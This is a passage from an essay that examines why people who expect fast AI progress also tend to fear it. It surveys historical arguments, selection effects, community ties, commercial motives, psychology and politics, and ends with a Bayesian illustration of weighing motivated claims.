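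They also disagreed about what would count as a good outcome. Joy's friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, told him that the merger with machines would come gradually and people would get used to it. Hillis had said he would accept a body of silicon if it let him live to 200. Kurzweil and Hillis looked forward to this future, but Joy saw a loss in it because he thought people who became machines might no longer be human.

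### An early case for slow and manageable change

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid answered Joy within weeks. Their *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000) compared his fears with the nuclear predictions of the 1950s, when enthusiasts expected a small reactor in every home and pessimists expected an apocalypse. Both groups had looked only at the technology. Protesters, regulators and worried neighbors then sharply slowed the growth of nuclear power. A longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), adds that experts in 1974 predicted some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with about 100.

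Brown and Duguid thought futurists tended to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if the first step made all the others trivial. They thought such forecasts left out how society responds, and saw genetically modified crops as a recent example. The industry had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, until consumers boycotted its products and farmers uprooted their crops.

Brown and Duguid's argument is an early form of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but it relied on machines being weak as well as institutions being strong. Brown and Duguid wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from building a machine with the language skills or common sense of a five-year-old. That claim now looks wrong, but Narayanan and Kapoor's version doesn't depend on it.

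The nuclear example also partly supports Joy. Society slowed nuclear power partly because of the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, so some of its defenses worked only after the harm was done. Those defenses also didn't prevent the nuclear arms race, Joy's main warning from history.

Michael Dertouzos of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made another early argument for slow change in a debate published as *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (2001). He accepted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep growing for a while, but argued that people use the chips, "and that's where exponential change stops". As an example, he said that word processors hadn't made anyone a better writer than Descartes.

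### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky began by trying to bring about superintelligence. In *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he called for a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He used "singularity" to mean the creation of intelligence greater than a human's. He already feared extinction, but from nanotechnology, and he wanted AI developed quickly so that it would come first and could prevent the disaster.

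In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes how loyalty to a side had shaped his plan to hurry AI. He grew up seeing scientists and engineers as the good side and people who had opposed vaccination and steam engines as the bad one. Anyone who said that technology had risks as well as benefits seemed to him to want either easy applause or a ban. When he realized in the late 1990s that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, he kept the plan and found a new reason for it.

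Yudkowsky gave up the plan in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he writes that he looked back at his 1997 designs and saw that they would have been fatal if they had done anything at all. Until then, he had believed that a superintelligence would be too smart to go wrong.

Yudkowsky became afraid of superintelligence because he stopped believing that great intelligence would bring good goals, not because he expected it sooner. He had already wanted it within a few years when he was hopeful about it. In 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute to build such an AI. It is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he and Soares argue that nobody should build one. The beliefs that AI will change the world quickly and that it is dangerous therefore go together partly because some people took superintelligence seriously first and came to fear it later.

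### Overpopulation on Mars

When this fear reached a wider public in the 2010s, many AI researchers answered that the danger was too far away to work on. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he saw no realistic path from current research to the feared outcome. As quoted in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, he compared preventing evil AI to fighting overpopulation on Mars, which might be a serious problem in hundreds of years but wasn't productive to work on now.

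Ng thought AI could do harm. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that Ng repeated the comparison at a conference and said in the same talk that robots would take people's jobs.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the opposite point with a story in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In TIME's summary, aliens email humanity to say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and get an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

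Russell is right that a distant danger can need early work, but how early depends on how long the work takes. If making AI safe takes 40 years of research, the research has to start within ten years if AI arrives in 50, but it can wait for centuries if AI arrives in 500. Ng could also reply that early research may be useless if nobody knows what the machines will be like. But his time scale of hundreds of years now looks much too long to most forecasters, and developers now have systems they can study, so the Mars comparison is weaker than it was.

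### Who takes up the work

People choose their careers partly by what they believe, and that can make two unrelated beliefs seem connected. Suppose 1,000 researchers divide evenly over whether advanced AI will come soon and, independently, over whether it will be dangerous. Each of the four combinations then has 250 people. If 20% of those who expect AI to come soon and be dangerous go into safety work, and 2% of the others do, the safety field has 65 people, 50 of whom hold both beliefs. Someone who learned about the debate from safety researchers would think the beliefs went together, even though they are unrelated among the full 1,000.

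The February 2026 survey of safety leaders looks like the result of such a process, since everyone in it expected AGI fairly soon and saw at least a 5% risk. Few people make a career of warning about a distant danger, and there is evidence that those who place the danger far in the future mostly keep quiet. Many of the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration thought the danger was real but distant, and they said so because researchers asked them.

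Selection doesn't explain Hinton and Bengio, who had spent decades building AI before they became afraid of it. It also applies to optimists, since someone who expects AI to be wonderful and close has good reason to start a company and talk about it, as Altman did. Selection therefore better explains why we hear little from people who expect slow progress and eventual catastrophe than why people who expect fast progress are often afraid. It may also explain Field's finding that people who know more about AI safety worry more.

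### Communities and their funders

A close community can pass on beliefs about AI's speed and danger together. In "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues trace much of the AI safety community to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good with money and careers. They say this community sustains itself through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions. A newcomer may get career advice, a grant and forecasts from people who know one another and hold similar views.

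Muehlhauser's study supports part of this account. About 70% of the individual forecasts in the collection he examined came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. A long list of forecasts can therefore contain far fewer independent opinions than it seems to. Muehlhauser did this work for Open Philanthropy, which was deciding how much to invest in AI risk, so here a funder published evidence against relying on such forecasts.

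Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, suspect that surveys have hidden the same influence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom set aside Kurzweil's and Vinge's arguments and relied on polls of experts. But about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run, and only 31% of those invited answered. This criticism of the polls is fair, but it matters less for current forecasts, because the 2023 survey of AI researchers drew on a much broader group and still produced even odds of human-level machines before 2050.

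Belonging to a community explains why people share beliefs, but not why they share these particular ones. The extropians, a futurist group of the 1990s, were also close-knit and expected rapid change, but they were hopeful about it. The philosopher Max More answered Joy on their website with *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). People in the same circles can also come to disagree. Barnett and Erdil worked at Epoch AI, whose forecasts safety researchers often use, before they co-founded Mechanize.

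### What sellers and critics gain

AI companies have a reason to claim that progress is fast, because such claims attract investors, customers and staff. Brown and Duguid call the digital age's forecasts a mixture of "naïve predicting and calculated posturing". They recall "vaporware", products that companies announced, sometimes only to discourage rivals, and never delivered.

A company has less to gain from calling its own product dangerous. Fisher and Severini quote Andreessen's explanation that some chief executives want regulation to protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors. This motive is plausible because large companies can usually afford to comply with rules that would ruin small ones. But warnings of extinction could also lead to rules that close a large company's laboratories, and an executive who wanted only to limit competition could argue for regulation on less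 alarming grounds.

During the AI boom of the early 1980s, investors put money into "expert systems" without anyone having to promise human-level machines or warn about them. Muehlhauser found that the excitement was mostly about these programs, which applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks. One of them saved the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by configuring computer orders.

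Many people also came to fear AI even though it was against their interests. Yudkowsky writes that researchers lose status as soon as they admit they aren't ready to write code, and that this was one reason he had found it hard to stop. Hinton left a job at Google. Ng, by contrast, dismissed the danger while he was building AI for Baidu, so commercial motives can give people a reason to dismiss the danger as well as to raise alarm.

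Critics can spread sellers' claims too. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and warns about their consequences. Joy is a good example, since he took his forecast of intelligent robots largely from an enthusiast. Bender and Hanna make a similar complaint about boosters and doomers.

Vinsel's idea explains how a critic can end up expecting fast progress without examining the evidence for it, but it can't be used to judge whether the boasts are true. Someone who warned in 2021 that AI would soon write most of a software company's code would have seemed to be repeating a sales pitch, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal data instead of relying on the company's announcements. The idea also doesn't account for people like Good and Vinge, who predicted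 superhuman machines long before anyone had such a machine to sell.

### Feelings and temperament

People often judge a technology by how they feel about it overall, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested this in 2000 in "The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits". When participants had to answer quickly, they became more likely to rate a technology's risk as low if they rated its benefit as high, and to rate its risk as high if they rated its benefit as low. In a second experiment, participants read about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. Those who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risks, though they had learned nothing new about them.

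This helps explain why some people see AI as all good or all bad, but it doesn't by itself predict a link with their views on speed. If anything, it suggests the wrong link, since someone who dislikes AI might think it harmful and useless (the slow-and-harmful view), while someone who likes it might think it safe and powerful (the fast-and-beneficial view). The public's answers in the 2026 expert panel fit this pattern better than the specialists' do, because the public expected slower progress and a worse effect on the country. Many specialists, like Amodei, expect both large benefits and large risks, which is the opposite of what the heuristic predicts.

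Hinton has suggested that utopians and pessimists differ because of mood. Fisher and Severini cite a 2023 interview in which he attributed his own concern to being "mildly depressed". Temperament could explain why he and LeCun, who know the technology equally well, disagree so much about where it will lead. But it doesn't easily explain why Hinton changed his mind in 2023, unless his temperament also changed that year.

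### Political sides

Beliefs about speed can also show which political side a person is on. Rapid, dangerous progress is an argument for emergency rules, so supporters of regulation have a reason to believe in it and opponents have a reason to doubt it. People may then adopt a whole set of views because their allies hold them.

In August 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that the "doomer" predictions had been wrong because the rapid takeoff they depended on had not happened. The leading models performed about equally well, and none had improved itself so much that its rivals couldn't catch up. Sacks treated evidence against speed as evidence against danger, which shows how an argument about policy can tie beliefs about the two together. His observation counted against anyone who thought a takeoff had already begun. It was weak evidence against *AI 2027*, which placed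 the takeoff two years later, and no evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, whose argument doesn't specify a date.

One official's argument doesn't show how common this kind of reasoning is. Researchers could test that by surveying people about their politics, timelines and fears, and checking whether the link between speed and danger is stronger among those who follow politics closely. Party politics can't have created the link, because Joy made it in 2000, when AI was hardly a political issue. Yudkowsky's account of his youth is better evidence that loyalty to a side can delay a change of mind, though his loyalty was to technology and kept him hopeful.

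### Why a belief's origin doesn't settle its truth

Each side can dismiss the other's beliefs by pointing to their origins. Andreessen calls the pessimists naive or self-interested. Fisher and Severini cite the AI critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace techno-optimism to a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics. But a suspicious origin isn't enough to refute a belief. If it were, it could refute both optimism and pessimism about the same technology. People can also reach a true belief for a bad reason. Someone might buy a smoke alarm because of a superstition and still be right that the house could catch fire.

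A person's motives do affect how much we should rely on their word. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that AI progress is about to speed up. A company announces that it is, but you think the company would say so 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it weren't. Your new estimate should be

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%.

The company's motive makes its announcement almost worthless as evidence, but the announcement shouldn't lower your estimate that a speed-up is real. An auditor who would report a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 20% if it weren't would raise your estimate from 50% to 80%. METR is closer to that auditor than Anthropic is, but it grew out of the AI safety community, so a sceptic could reasonably discount its judgments somewhat and put more weight on the measurements behind them.
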